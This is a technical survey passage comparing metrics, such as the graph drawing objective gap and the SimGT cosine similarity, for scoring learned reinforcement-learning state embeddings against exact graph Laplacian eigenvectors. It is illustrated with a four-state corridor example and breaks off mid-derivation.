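# Metrics for scoring learned state embeddings against exact Laplacian eigenvectors

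## The exact eigenvectors and what counts as agreeing with them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a cell of a maze, then takes an action and moves to a next state. Most environments have far too many states for the agent to learn about each one separately, so researchers train a state embedding, a function that maps each state to a short vector of d numbers. This function is usually a neural network. One well-studied embedding, the Laplacian representation, takes its coordinates from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which states lead to which.

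In a large environment, nobody can write down the graph Laplacian, so a network has to approximate its eigenvectors from sampled experience. If the environment is small, a computer can find them directly by numerical eigendecomposition, and the network can be scored against the result. However, several different matrices are called the graph Laplacian, and their eigenvectors can differ. Even a single matrix determines its eigenvectors only up to certain changes, such as a flip of sign. Two researchers testing the same network in the same maze can therefore reach different scores.

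### From states to a matrix

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The policy and the environment's dynamics together determine the transition matrix P, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that an agent in state s will be in state s′ one step later. Experiments on the Laplacian representation mostly use a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, so that P reflects the layout of the environment rather than any particular goal.

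Take a corridor of four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4. The agent steps left or right with equal probability, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it was. Now treat the states as the nodes of a graph, with an edge between each pair of neighbours. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for every such pair and 0 elsewhere. The degree matrix D is diagonal and holds the number of neighbours of each state. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, which for the corridor is

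```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   2  -1   0
 0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

A function f on the states is a list of four numbers, one per state. Multiplying it by L gives, at each state x, the sum of f(x) − f(y) over the neighbours y of x. *Proto-Value Functions* (Mahadevan, 2005), which brought this matrix into reinforcement learning, works out the formula for a chain of any length. At an inner state i, it is 2f(i) − f(i−1) − f(i+1), the negative of a discrete second derivative.

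An eigenvector of L is a non-zero function e that L merely rescales, so that Le = λe; the number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix with n rows has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the usual convention gives each of them length one. The corridor's are these:

| Eigenvalue | Value at states 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.586 | (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653) |
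| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
| 3.414 | (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271) |

They are cosine waves read off at four points, with no half-wave, one, two and three half-waves along the corridor.

### Why the smallest eigenvectors are useful

In the literature, the "smallest" eigenvectors are those with the smallest eigenvalues, and they are the smoothest. For any function f, the inner product of f with Lf equals the sum of (f(x) − f(y))² over all edges, and for an eigenvector of length one this sum is the eigenvalue. The second eigenvector of the corridor changes by 0.382, 0.541 and 0.382 along the three edges, and the squares add up to 0.586. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the eigenvectors in this order as starting with a constant function and then oscillating more and more. In a building with several rooms, the early eigenvectors distinguish the rooms and later ones capture detail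 within them, according to Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall can have very different values because no edge joins them.

Smoothness matters because of the value function, which gives for each state the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The value of a state depends on the values of the states it leads to, so neighbouring states tend to have similar values. For a symmetric P the argument can be made exact, and Gomez Noriega (2023), in the master's thesis *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, sets it out. The value function v satisfies v = r + γPv, where r lists the expected reward in each state. Solving for v and expanding in eigenvectors gives

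v = Σ ⟨eᵢ, r⟩ eᵢ / (1 − γpᵢ),

where pᵢ is the eigenvalue of P that belongs to eᵢ, and ⟨eᵢ, r⟩ is the sum over states of eᵢ times r. With γ = 0.9 the corridor's four eigenvectors enter with weights of 10, 2.75, 1 and 0.61. Suppose that only d terms may stay and that an adversary then picks the reward, subject to a fixed length. The best terms to keep are those with the largest weights, which belong to the smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian.

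Mahadevan called the eigenvectors proto-value functions because they serve as building blocks for the value function of any task in the same environment. One of his examples was a three-room grid with 1,260 states, a reward of 10 at a single goal and γ = 0.99. Ten eigenvectors produced what he called a reasonable likeness of the optimal value function, and twenty a fairly accurate one.

### Choices behind the word "exact"

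The formula D − A is still widely used. *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) all define their ground truth with it. If A holds only zeros and ones, the policy affects only which states are adjacent. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses the same formula, but its nodes are state-action pairs, so even the length of an eigenvector depends on a paper's choice of nodes.

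Other papers define the Laplacian from the transition matrix P, which makes it depend on the policy. *The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) defines it as the identity matrix I minus a symmetrised form of P. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) generalises this to I − f(P), where f is any function that returns a symmetric matrix. In the corridor, P is already symmetric and I − P is exactly half of D − A, so the eigenvectors are the same and every eigenvalue is halved. The choice of Laplacian therefore doesn't affect a score that uses only eigenvectors, but an eigenvalue error is meaningless unless the learned and exact eigenvalues refer to the same matrix.

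That agreement is fragile. Change one detail of the corridor, so that an agent at the end wall always turns back instead of sometimes staying put. The probability of going from state 1 to state 2 is now 1, and the probability of the return step is still one half, so P is no longer symmetric. The agent also spends twice as much time in each middle state as in each end state: the long-run visit frequencies are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. Wu and colleagues handle this case by weighting each state by its visit frequency in every sum, including the sums that define length and right angles. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, translate the definition into an ordinary matrix,

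L = I − ½(P + Φ⁻¹PᵀΦ),

where Φ is the diagonal matrix of visit frequencies and Pᵀ is P with rows and columns exchanged. They warn that readers easily miss the weighting. Without it the formula becomes I − ½(P + Pᵀ), which is the same matrix when the agent visits all states equally often and in general a different one otherwise. Giorgi and colleagues found incorrect general expressions in the paper by Gomez and colleagues and in a 2023 paper by Touati, Rapin and Ollivier. The slips do not affect the main results of either, since both works deal mainly with symmetric transitions, and Gomez and colleagues give a correct version in their appendix. Shehmar and colleagues still print the unweighted formula as the common choice.

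The corridor shows how much hangs on this.

| Laplacian | At the end wall | Eigenvalues | Second eigenvector, length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| D − A | no effect | 0, 0.586, 2, 3.414 | (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653) |
| I − P | stays put | 0, 0.293, 1, 1.707 | the same |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | stays put | 0, 0.725, 0.900, 0.939 | the same |
| I − ½(P + Φ⁻¹PᵀΦ) | turns back | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 | (0.632, 0.316, −0.316, −0.632) |
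| I − ½(P + Pᵀ) | turns back | −0.041, 0.459, 1.541, 2.041 | (0.574, 0.413, −0.413, −0.574) |
| Normalised | turns back | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 | (0.577, 0.408, −0.408, −0.577) |

The unweighted formula yields a negative eigenvalue and does not have the constant function as an eigenvector. The weighted formula avoids both problems, but its eigenvectors are orthogonal only under the weighted inner product. For example, its third eigenvector, (0.632, −0.316, −0.316, 0.632), has an ordinary dot product of 0.316 with the constant eigenvector. A cosine that ignores visit frequencies would therefore show an overlap between two correct coordinates.

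The normalised Laplacian in the last row is D^(−½)(D − A)D^(−½), which Mahadevan also implemented. It has the same eigenvalues as the weighted matrix, and its eigenvectors are those of the weighted matrix with each entry multiplied by the square root of that state's degree. Fan Chung extended the construction to one-way transitions, using visit frequencies in place of degrees. A convenient way to compute the ground truth is to decompose this symmetric matrix and divide each eigenvector entry by the square root of that state's visit frequency.

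The "discounted" row uses a Laplacian built from transitions over multiple steps. In their appendix, Wu and colleagues replace P with a mixture of the transition probabilities over 1, 2, 3 and more steps, in which τ steps have weight γ^(τ−1) − γ^τ. They report that this version worked better in their reinforcement learning tasks. The table uses a similar Laplacian from Gomez and colleagues, I − (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹, which also counts zero steps. Gomez Noriega shows that when P is symmetric, the discounted and one-step Laplacians have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue 1 − p becomes γ(1 − p)/(1 − γp). This keeps the eigenvalues in the same order but changes their spacing. The corridor's second and third eigenvalues are 0.707 apart for the one-step Laplacian and 0.175 apart for the discounted one.

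A further mismatch arises because a network learns from recorded episodes rather than from P itself. If the episodes are short and start from only a few places, the recorded states do not follow the long-run visit frequencies. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and add a small reset probability to the transitions so that the theory holds, but in practice they leave the reset jumps out of training, so the match is approximate. A network may thus converge to the eigenvectors of a slightly different matrix from the one the experimenter decomposed, and the difference would count as the network's error in any score.

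Eigendecomposition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, as Shehmar and colleagues note, so it is fast for a grid of a few hundred cells. Continuous spaces have no finite matrix to decompose, so Wang and colleagues approximated the ground truth for two such environments by finite differences with a five-point stencil. This method lays a fine grid with spacing h over the floor plan and replaces the continuous Laplace operator at each point with four times the value there minus the sum of the values at the four nearest points, all divided by h². Away from the walls, this is the same as D − A up to the factor h². An older technique, the Nyström extension, interpolates eigenvectors from sampled states to new ones. Mahadevan applied it to continuous domains in a longer paper also titled *Proto-value Functions*. Both methods introduce some error into the eigenvectors used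 as ground truth.

### Differences that a score can ignore

The matrix does not determine the signs of its eigenvectors. If e is an eigenvector, then so is −e, with the same eigenvalue. Nothing about a corridor, for example, makes its left end positive rather than negative, and eigendecomposition software returns whichever sign its arithmetic produces. An embedding with d coordinates therefore has 2^d equally correct versions, so a score that depends on sign would be close to useless.

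Whether order should matter is more debatable. The eigenvalues determine the order of the eigenvectors, so an embedding that lists the right functions in the wrong order is strictly wrong, even though every coordinate is a true eigenvector. Gomez and colleagues proved that training with their augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO) has an equilibrium at any selection of eigenvectors in any order, but that the only stable equilibrium is the eigenvectors with the d smallest eigenvalues, correctly sorted. A score that compares coordinates index by index counts a swap as an error, while one that first pairs each coordinate with its best match does not. Numbering conventions also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues count the constant function as the first coordinate, while Shehmar and colleagues discard it as uninformative, so the second eigenvector in Wang et al. is the first in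 Shehmar et al.

When an eigenvalue is repeated, no convention makes its eigenvectors unique. Joining the two ends of the corridor gives a ring of four states with eigenvalues 0, 2, 2 and 4. The functions (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), scaled to length one, are eigenvectors for the eigenvalue 2. So are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), scaled the same way, and any other pair at right angles in the same plane. Software will return one pair, but a network that has learned another is equally correct. The uniqueness proofs of Wang and colleagues and of Gomez and colleagues both assume distinct eigenvalues, an assumption that fails on symmetric grids. The problem is worse when the first d eigenvectors include only one of a repeated pair. With d = 2 on the ring, even the span of the embedding, meaning the set of functions that weighted sums of its coordinates can produce, is arbitrary.

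Rotating the whole span, by contrast, produces functions that are not eigenvectors. Rotation here means mixing the coordinates by any orthogonal matrix, including reflections. Wu and colleagues stated that they sought the eigenvectors only "subject to rotation of the basis", and their training loss, the graph drawing objective (GDO), has the same value for every rotation. Whether a score should ignore rotation depends on how the embedding will be used. A value function built as a weighted sum of coordinates needs only the span, and distances between states don't change under rotation. But a method that rewards the agent for increasing a single coordinate needs the individual eigenvector, which a rotated embedding does not provide.

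The last freedom is scale, since any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector and unit length is only a convention. Training losses that average over states typically push the mean of the squared outputs toward 1, rather than their sum. With n equally visited states, the network's outputs are then √n times larger than the unit-length eigenvectors. A common factor like this is harmless as long as the score divides it out.

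Scaling coordinates by different factors changes the embedding's geometry. Shehmar and colleagues divide each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue so that squared distances in the embedding approximate commute time, the expected number of steps for a random walk from one state to another and back. In the corridor, the unscaled second and third eigenvectors place state 1 at a distance of 1.36 from state 3 and 1.31 from state 4, so the far end appears nearer than the cell before it. Rescaling corrects this order, giving distances of 1.40 and 1.71. A score that normalises each coordinate before comparing cannot distinguish the two embeddings.

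### The corridor and its rotated copy

The running example uses the corridor with L = D − A and keeps three coordinates: the constant function and the second and third eigenvectors. All four eigenvalues are distinct, so each eigenvector is unique up to sign and scale. The example also includes a rotated copy of this exact embedding, which keeps the constant coordinate and replaces the other two with their sum and difference, each divided by √2 to keep unit length.

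| State | Exact, 2nd | Exact, 3rd | Copy, 2nd (sum) | Copy, 3rd (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.271 | −0.5 | −0.162 | 0.545 |
| 3 | −0.271 | −0.5 | −0.545 | 0.162 |
| 4 | −0.653 | 0.5 | −0.108 | −0.815 |

The copy's coordinates are still orthogonal, they span the same functions, and every distance between two states is unchanged. But neither of the new coordinates is an eigenvector. L multiplies the two eigenvectors in the sum by different numbers, 0.586 and 2, so the result is not a multiple of the sum. The exact second coordinate falls steadily from one end of the corridor to the other, whereas its replacement falls to a low point at state 3 and then rises. Later sections score this copy with each metric. Where a metric leaves out the constant function, only the two altered coordinates count.

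## Four rooms, 2018: scoring by the gap in the training objective

Wu and colleagues scored their embeddings with the graph drawing objective, which they had also used for training. In a small four-room maze, they computed the objective for each learned embedding and subtracted the lowest value any embedding could reach. The rotated copy of the corridor has a gap of zero, which is a perfect score.

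### Deriving the objective

GDO began as a way to draw graphs. Giorgi and colleagues credit it to a 2003 paper by Yehuda Koren. The aim is to place the nodes so that linked nodes end up close together. *Spectral Graph Drawing*, a chapter of university lecture notes, pictures a spring along every edge and prefers the drawing that stretches the springs least. For a single coordinate f, the sum of squared differences across edges is ⟨f, Lf⟩, as the previous section showed. For d coordinates the objective is

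G = ⟨f₁, Lf₁⟩ + … + ⟨f_d, Lf_d⟩.

Without a constraint, placing every node at the same point minimizes G, giving a value of zero. GDO therefore requires the coordinate vectors to be orthonormal.

Expanding each coordinate in the exact eigenvectors turns G into Σ wᵢλᵢ, where wᵢ is the sum of ⟨f_k, eᵢ⟩² over the d coordinates. This wᵢ is the share of eigenvector eᵢ that lies inside the span of the embedding. It is 1 if the span contains eᵢ and 0 if the two are at right angles. The shares add up to d and none can exceed 1, so G is smallest when the d smallest eigenvalues each have a share of 1 and the rest have 0. The minimum is therefore λ₁ + … + λ_d, which for three coordinates in the corridor is 0 + 0.586 + 2 = 2.586.

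Since the shares depend only on the span, rotating the coordinates does not change G. *Spectral Graph Drawing* proves this using the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Let R be the matrix with one row per state and one column per coordinate, so that G is the trace of RᵀLR. A rotation Q replaces R with RQ, and the trace of QᵀRᵀLRQ equals the trace of RᵀLR. In the corridor, the copy's two altered coordinates contribute 1.293 each and the corresponding exact eigenvectors contribute 0.586 and 2, so both pairs add up to 2.586.

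In a large environment L is unavailable, but a batch of recorded transitions is enough to estimate G. With the Laplacian of Wu and colleagues, G equals half the average of Σ (f_k(u) − f_k(v))², where u is a state drawn according to the visit frequencies and v is the state that follows it.

The constraint becomes a penalty, β Σ (E[f_j f_k] − δ_jk)², summed over all pairs of coordinates. Here E is the average over states, δ_jk is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring an average taken over a small batch would give a biased estimate, so Wu and colleagues draw two independent states u and v and multiply one factor from each. With φ(u) for the embedding of u, the summed product simplifies to

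(φ(u)·φ(v))² − |φ(u)|² − |φ(v)|² + d.

Only dot products and lengths appear in it, and a rotation preserves both. The penalty therefore does nothing to select the individual eigenvectors either.

Gomez and colleagues point out that a finite β shifts the minimum away from the exact solution. Minimising λa² + β(a² − 1)² over the length a of a coordinate gives a squared length of 1 − λ/(2β) instead of 1, and zero once λ reaches 2β. For the corridor with L = I − P and β = 1, the squared lengths are 1, 0.854 and 0.5. The coordinates still span the correct subspace until one of them shrinks to zero.

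### From an embedding to a score

The evaluation has four steps:

1. Run the network on every state and collect the outputs in a matrix with one row per state and d columns.
2. Replace the columns by d orthonormal ones with the same span, using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation.
3. Compute G for the new columns.
4. Subtract the optimum, λ₁ + … + λ_d.

Without step 2, an embedding could beat the optimum by breaking the constraint. For instance, halving every coordinate would cut G to a quarter. After orthonormalisation, the gap cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the embedding spans d eigenvectors whose eigenvalues add up to the minimum.

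The same step discards any stretching or skewing of the coordinates, including the shrinkage caused by a finite β. It also restores weak directions to full length, so a nearly collapsed coordinate that is mostly noise counts as much as any other. Ordinary SVD weights all states equally, which agrees with the frequency-weighted Laplacian only if the agent visits them equally often. A random walk on a grid does so when a blocked move leaves the agent in place.

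### The experiment

The maze is a 15-by-15 grid with 152 open cells, four actions and deterministic moves. Wu and colleagues let a uniformly random policy run for episodes of 50 steps from random starting cells, and they trained on between 500 and 20,000 sampled transitions. They presented the state to the learner in three ways:

| Input | What the learner receives | Function trained with GDO |
|---|---|---|
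| One-hot | 152 numbers, all zero except a 1 for the current cell | Linear map |
| Position | The two grid coordinates, scaled to lie between −1 and 1 | Network with two hidden layers of 200 units |
| Image | A 15-by-15 colour picture seen from above | Network with three convolutional layers |

The main comparison used d = 20, and the appendix repeats it with d = 50 and d = 100. Every run used 100,000 training steps, β = d/20, and a Laplacian built from one-step transitions.

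Both rival methods explicitly decompose a matrix. The first, from *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017), subtracts each state's input from the next state's, stacks the differences as rows of a matrix T, and decomposes T. With one-hot inputs, each row holds one 1 and one −1, so TᵀT is exactly the Laplacian D − A of a graph whose edges are weighted by how often the agent crossed them. The second, which Machado published the same year with other co-authors, stacks learned successor representations instead. A successor representation lists how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted.

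GDO had the smaller gap with all three inputs, and Wu and colleagues report that it did well even with few transitions. With enough data, its gap approached zero with all three. The gap for the method based on stacked transitions approached zero only with one-hot inputs and levelled off well above zero with images. Wu and colleagues called it surprising that both competing methods did worse than GDO even with one-hot inputs, the setting for which their theory was written.

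For the transition method, sampling explains at least part of that loss. The method's guarantee assumes that T contains every transition exactly once. The maze has 152 × 4 = 608 state-action pairs, so 500 samples cannot cover them all. At 20,000 samples each pair appears about 33 times on average, so uneven counts matter much less.

The other two inputs are a weaker test of that method. Its coordinates are weighted sums of the input numbers, and a position has only two numbers, so the method can produce at most two independent functions from it. Scoring it at d = 20 requires 18 more directions. The appendix doesn't explain where they came from, but a large gap was inevitable.

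The difficulty with images is different, and the poor result may come from a detail of the implementation. A move changes only two cells of the picture, so each row of T is the one-hot row with a fixed colour difference in place of the 1. In principle the method should find the same functions as before. But a picture has 675 numbers, and the differences between pictures of the 152 states span at most 151 directions. That leaves at least 524 directions in which no transition changes anything, and each of them gives a function that is constant over the maze. A program that simply takes the 20 smallest singular values would select 20 of these directions.

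Wu and colleagues also varied β, with position inputs and 2,000 transitions. A larger β should always help if the optimisation is exact, but stochastic gradient descent works poorly when the penalty dominates. The best β rose with d, which fits the shrinkage formula. A larger embedding includes eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues, and these need a stronger penalty to keep their length.

The size of the gaps is harder to interpret. Eigenvalues of the Laplacian that Wu and colleagues define lie between 0 and 2, so with d = 20 no gap can exceed 40. The gap for a randomly chosen span would average less than 20, because the mean eigenvalue is at most 1. Yet the vertical axis of their figure runs to 60 for one-hot inputs and to 50 for the other two input types. The plotted values may be on another scale, such as that of D − A, whose eigenvalues on a four-action grid are four times as large. A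 constant factor would not change the ranking of the methods, but the gaps cannot be compared with those from another paper.

### What the gap measures

Principal component analysis (PCA), the statistical method that keeps the d directions in which data vary most, poses the same problem with the order of the eigenvalues reversed. Reiss and Wahl (2016), in *Non-asymptotic upper bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA*, derive an identity for its excess error that carries over directly. For any number μ,

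gap = Σ (μ − λᵢ)(1 − wᵢ) + Σ (λⱼ − μ)wⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the d wanted eigenvectors and the second over all the others. If μ lies between λ_d and λ_{d+1}, no term is negative. The first sum charges for whatever is missing from the span and the second for whatever has replaced it, each in proportion to the distance of the eigenvalue from μ. The gap is thus an error in the span, weighted by differences between eigenvalues.

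The corridor shows the effect of the weights. Each embedding below includes the constant function and two further coordinates.

| Other two coordinates | Gap with D − A | Gap with I − P | Gap with discounted Laplacian, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 2nd and 3rd | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd and 4th | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.039 |
| 3rd and 4th | 2.828 | 1.414 | 0.214 |

The last two embeddings have equal geometric error, since each replaces one wanted eigenvector with an unwanted one. But the gap for losing the second eigenvector is twice as large as for losing the third under the first two Laplacians, and more than five times as large under the discounted one. The discounted Laplacian also reduces the gap for losing the third to 0.039, even though the embedding is the same, because it brings the upper eigenvalues closer together.

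In the four-room maze, such swaps, which barely change the objective, are hard to avoid. The maze's 152 eigenvalues lie in an interval of length 2, so neighbours are on average at most 0.013 apart. Exchanging the 20th eigenvector for the 21st would typically add about that much to the gap, too little to see on an axis that runs to 50. An inequality from Reiss and Wahl, translated to the Laplacian, shows that the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles is at most the gap divided by λ_{d+1} − λ_d. These angles measure how far two subspaces are from coinciding. With a spacing of 0.013, a gap of 0.013 is still compatible with one completely wrong direction, and a gap of 0.13 with ten.

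Whether this tolerance is a fault depends on how the embedding is used. Reiss and Wahl consider the excess error better suited than subspace distance to many reconstruction and prediction tasks. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues also have nearly equal weights in the value-function expansion of the previous section, so in the worst case an agent loses little if it has one instead of the other. The gap also stays well defined when λ_d equals λ_{d+1}, whereas the distance to the target subspace does not. On the ring of four states with d = 2, the constant function together with any eigenvector for the eigenvalue 2 correctly has a gap of zero.

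Comparisons across embedding sizes are less reliable because the largest possible gap changes with d and with the maze. It equals the sum of the d largest eigenvalues minus the sum of the d smallest. At d = 152, an embedding with independent coordinates would span every function on the states and have a gap of zero, whatever it had learned.

The score's insensitivity to rotation and scale matters more. Given Wu and colleagues' stated goal, the rotated copy should score zero. But they later used distances in the embedding as rewards in goal-reaching tests. Because SVD removes any unequal stretching of the coordinates, a low gap does not guarantee useful distances.

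Rotation is a problem for the work of Machado and colleagues because their method discovers options, which are behaviours lasting several steps, and derives each one from a separate eigenvector. When the inputs are one-hot and each transition appears once, their decomposition returns the individual eigenvectors wherever the eigenvalues are distinct. Perfectly trained GDO may return any rotation of those eigenvectors, but the gap would be zero for both methods.

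## Room and maze environments, 2021: cosine similarity eigenvector by eigenvector

In 2021 Wang and colleagues tried to recover the individual eigenvectors, not just their span. They altered GDO so that a rotation raises the loss, and they scored each learned coordinate against the exact eigenvector of the same index. The original GDO scored poorly in every environment they tried, but their results don't show that it had learned the wrong span.

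### Weights that penalise a rotation

The generalized graph drawing objective (GGDO) keeps the orthonormality constraint and gives each term of GDO its own weight:

c₁⟨f₁, Lf₁⟩ + … + c_d⟨f_d, Lf_d⟩, with c₁ > c₂ > … > c_d > 0.

The default weights are d, d − 1, and so on down to 1. Since the first coordinate has the largest weight, the loss is lowest when that coordinate takes the smallest eigenvalue, the second the next smallest, and so on. In the corridor with weights 3, 2 and 1, the exact embedding has a loss of 2 × 0.586 + 2 = 3.172. The rotated copy's two altered coordinates contribute 1.293 each before weighting, so its loss is (2 + 1) × 1.293 = 3.879.

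Wang and colleagues prove that the exact eigenvectors are the only minimum, up to sign, under two assumptions: the first d eigenvalues are distinct, and every learned coordinate lies in the span of the first d eigenvectors. The second assumption lets them write the embedding as a rotation of the exact one. They then rearrange the excess loss into a sum over neighbouring eigenvalues, in which each difference λ_{k+1} − λ_k has a multiplier that cannot be negative. The multiplier is at least c_k − c_{k+1} times the squared overlap between the first k coordinates and the later eigenvectors. If only two neighbouring coordinates mix, through an angle θ, the excess is exactly

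(c_k − c_{k+1})(λ_{k+1} − λ_k) sin²θ.

This is zero for every θ when the weights are equal, as they are in GDO. It is also zero when the eigenvalues are equal, whatever the weights.

The assumption about the span can be replaced with a weaker one, that λ_d is smaller than λ_{d+1}. With the default weights, GGDO is the sum of d graph drawing objectives, one for the first coordinate alone, one for the first two, and so on up to all d. Each is at its minimum only if its coordinates span the corresponding smallest eigenvectors, and this fixes the coordinates one at a time. Ryu, Zhou and Wornell (2025), in *Revisiting Orbital Minimization Method for Neural Operator Decomposition*, use the same nesting with a different loss, and their uniqueness theorem requires only that the first d + 1 eigenvalues be distinct.

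Wang and colleagues checked both of their assumptions on their two grid environments. The ten smallest eigenvalues were distinct, and the cosine distance between each coordinate and its projection onto the correct span stayed close to zero throughout training. They ran this check to support the theorem about GGDO and report no equivalent check for embeddings trained with GDO.

A network cannot enforce the constraint exactly, so it minimises a version with a penalty, as with GDO. If the penalty is strong enough to keep every coordinate from vanishing, the penalised loss is lowest at the true eigenvectors in the right order, each shortened as under GDO, which does not affect the cosine. Gomez and colleagues argue that the theorem does not carry over, because any equilibrium of the penalised loss must violate orthonormality, and gradient descent can therefore still settle on rotated eigenvectors.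 At the minimum, however, the eigenvectors violate orthonormality only by being shortened. A rotated result would have to come from training that never reached this minimum, which the theorem does not rule out.

### SimGT, the mean absolute cosine

Wang and colleagues call their score SimGT, for similarity to the ground truth, and print it as

SimGT = (1/d) Σᵢ |Σₛ fᵢ(s) eᵢ(s)|,

where the inner sum runs over states and the outer one over coordinates. The absolute value corrects for the arbitrary sign of each eigenvector, and it applies to each coordinate separately, before the average.

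The inner sum is a cosine only if the learned coordinate has length one, because the formula does not divide by the coordinate's length. Training with the penalty produces a length of about √n instead, so with 271 states the printed formula would give a perfect coordinate a score of about 16.5. Wang and colleagues call the quantity a cosine similarity and give its range as 0 to 1, so their reported numbers must include the missing division. Recomputing the score correctly requires dividing by the coordinate's actual length. The penalty makes the coordinate somewhat shorter than √n, and dividing by √n would count that shortening as an error of direction.

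In the corridor, the rotated copy's altered coordinates have cosines of 0.707 and −0.707 with the eigenvectors of the same index. The copy therefore scores 0.707, or 0.805 if the constant function is counted as a third coordinate with a cosine of 1. The table's two cosine columns exclude the constant. The last column pairs each coordinate with whichever eigenvector gives the best total.

| Other two coordinates | GDO gap | GGDO gap | Cosine by index | Cosine by best pairing |
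|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 2nd and 3rd | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same two, swapped | 0 | 1.414 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated copy | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2nd and 4th | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3rd and 4th | 2.828 | 4.243 | 0 | 0.5 |

When coordinates are matched to eigenvectors by index, the swapped embedding scores lower than the one missing the third eigenvector, even though the swapped embedding has the correct span. It also gets the same score as the embedding in the last row, which is missing the smoothest non-constant function. Both scores are correct because the metric measures only whether coordinate i matches eigenvector i.

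### SimRUN, agreement between training runs

A second score, SimRUN, compares each learned coordinate with the same coordinate from another training run instead of with the exact eigenvector. Wang and colleagues state that a larger value implies "larger inconsistency" between the two runs, but their formula gives larger values to more consistent runs. Identical runs score 1, and runs whose corresponding coordinates are at right angles score 0. Their conclusion is consistent with the formula, since they report that three runs of GGDO agreed closely, whereas three runs of GDO produced visibly different coordinates.

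SimRUN needs no ground truth, so researchers can compute it where eigendecomposition is impossible. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) and *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) similarly compare representations from different random initialisations when the true factors behind a data set are unknown. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than accuracy, because a method that makes the same mistake in every run scores 1. Two correct runs can also disagree when an eigenvalue is repeated.

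### Six settings, two losses

The experiment used two grids and two continuous environments. GridRoom is a 20-by-20 grid of sixteen rooms with 271 states, and GridMaze is an 18-by-18 grid with 161 states. In their continuous counterparts, PointRoom and PointMaze, a ball of diameter 1 takes small steps in any direction. Wang and colleagues used a uniformly random policy to collect 100,000 transitions for each grid in 50-step episodes, and a million for each continuous environment in 500-step episodes. They trained networks with ten outputs for 200,000 iterations, with a penalty weight of 1, and averaged SimGT over three runs.

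| Environment | Input | GDO | GGDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridRoom | Position | 0.239 | 0.991 |
| GridMaze | Position | 0.220 | 0.962 |
| GridRoom | Image | 0.310 | 0.985 |
| GridMaze | Image | 0.229 | 0.984 |
| PointRoom | Position | 0.239 | 0.963 |
| PointMaze | Position | 0.255 | 0.779 |

Training used the discounted multi-step transitions of Wu and colleagues, with γ = 0.9, while the ground truth on the grids came from D − A. The eigenvectors are the same here because blocked moves leave the agent in place, which makes the transition matrix symmetric. The discounting may even help GGDO, because it multiplies eigenvalues close to zero by about ten and so widens the differences between them. According to the excess-loss formula, these differences separate one coordinate from the next.

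The exact weights made little difference. Wang and colleagues tried two other sets of weights, one that drops most between the early coordinates and one that drops most between the late ones. On GridMaze these scored 0.952 and 0.960, against 0.968 for the default. On GridRoom they scored 0.991 and 0.965, against 0.991 for the default. The default scored 0.962 on GridMaze in the main comparison and 0.968 in this one, so differences of less than 0.01 probably mean nothing.

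The last two rows of the main table need more caution, because their reference is the finite-difference approximation and the score sums over sampled states instead of all states. PointRoom reached 0.963 with the same procedure, so the approximation does not always lead to a low score, but it may work less well for PointMaze. The corridors there are 2 units wide and the ball's centre must stay at least half a unit from each wall, so it can move only within a strip 1 unit wide. Wang and colleagues do not say whether their finite-difference grid covered this strip or the whole floor. They also checked for distinct eigenvalues only in the two grid environments, so a pair of close eigenvalues could be another reason for PointMaze's score of 0.779.

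### What a random rotation would score

GDO's scores, which look like complete failure, should be compared with those of a randomly rotated correct span, because GDO is meant to recover the correct span in an arbitrary basis. Wang and colleagues do not give this baseline, and the derivation below does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

Write the embedding as the exact eigenvectors multiplied by a rotation matrix Q. The cosine between coordinate i and eigenvector i is then the diagonal entry qᵢᵢ. If Q is uniformly random, each of its columns is a random direction in d dimensions. One way to produce such a direction is to draw d independent standard normal numbers and divide them by the length of the resulting vector. The length is independent of the direction, so the expected absolute value of one entry is the expected absolute value of a normal number divided by the expected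 length. The first is √(2/π) and the second is √2 Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Therefore

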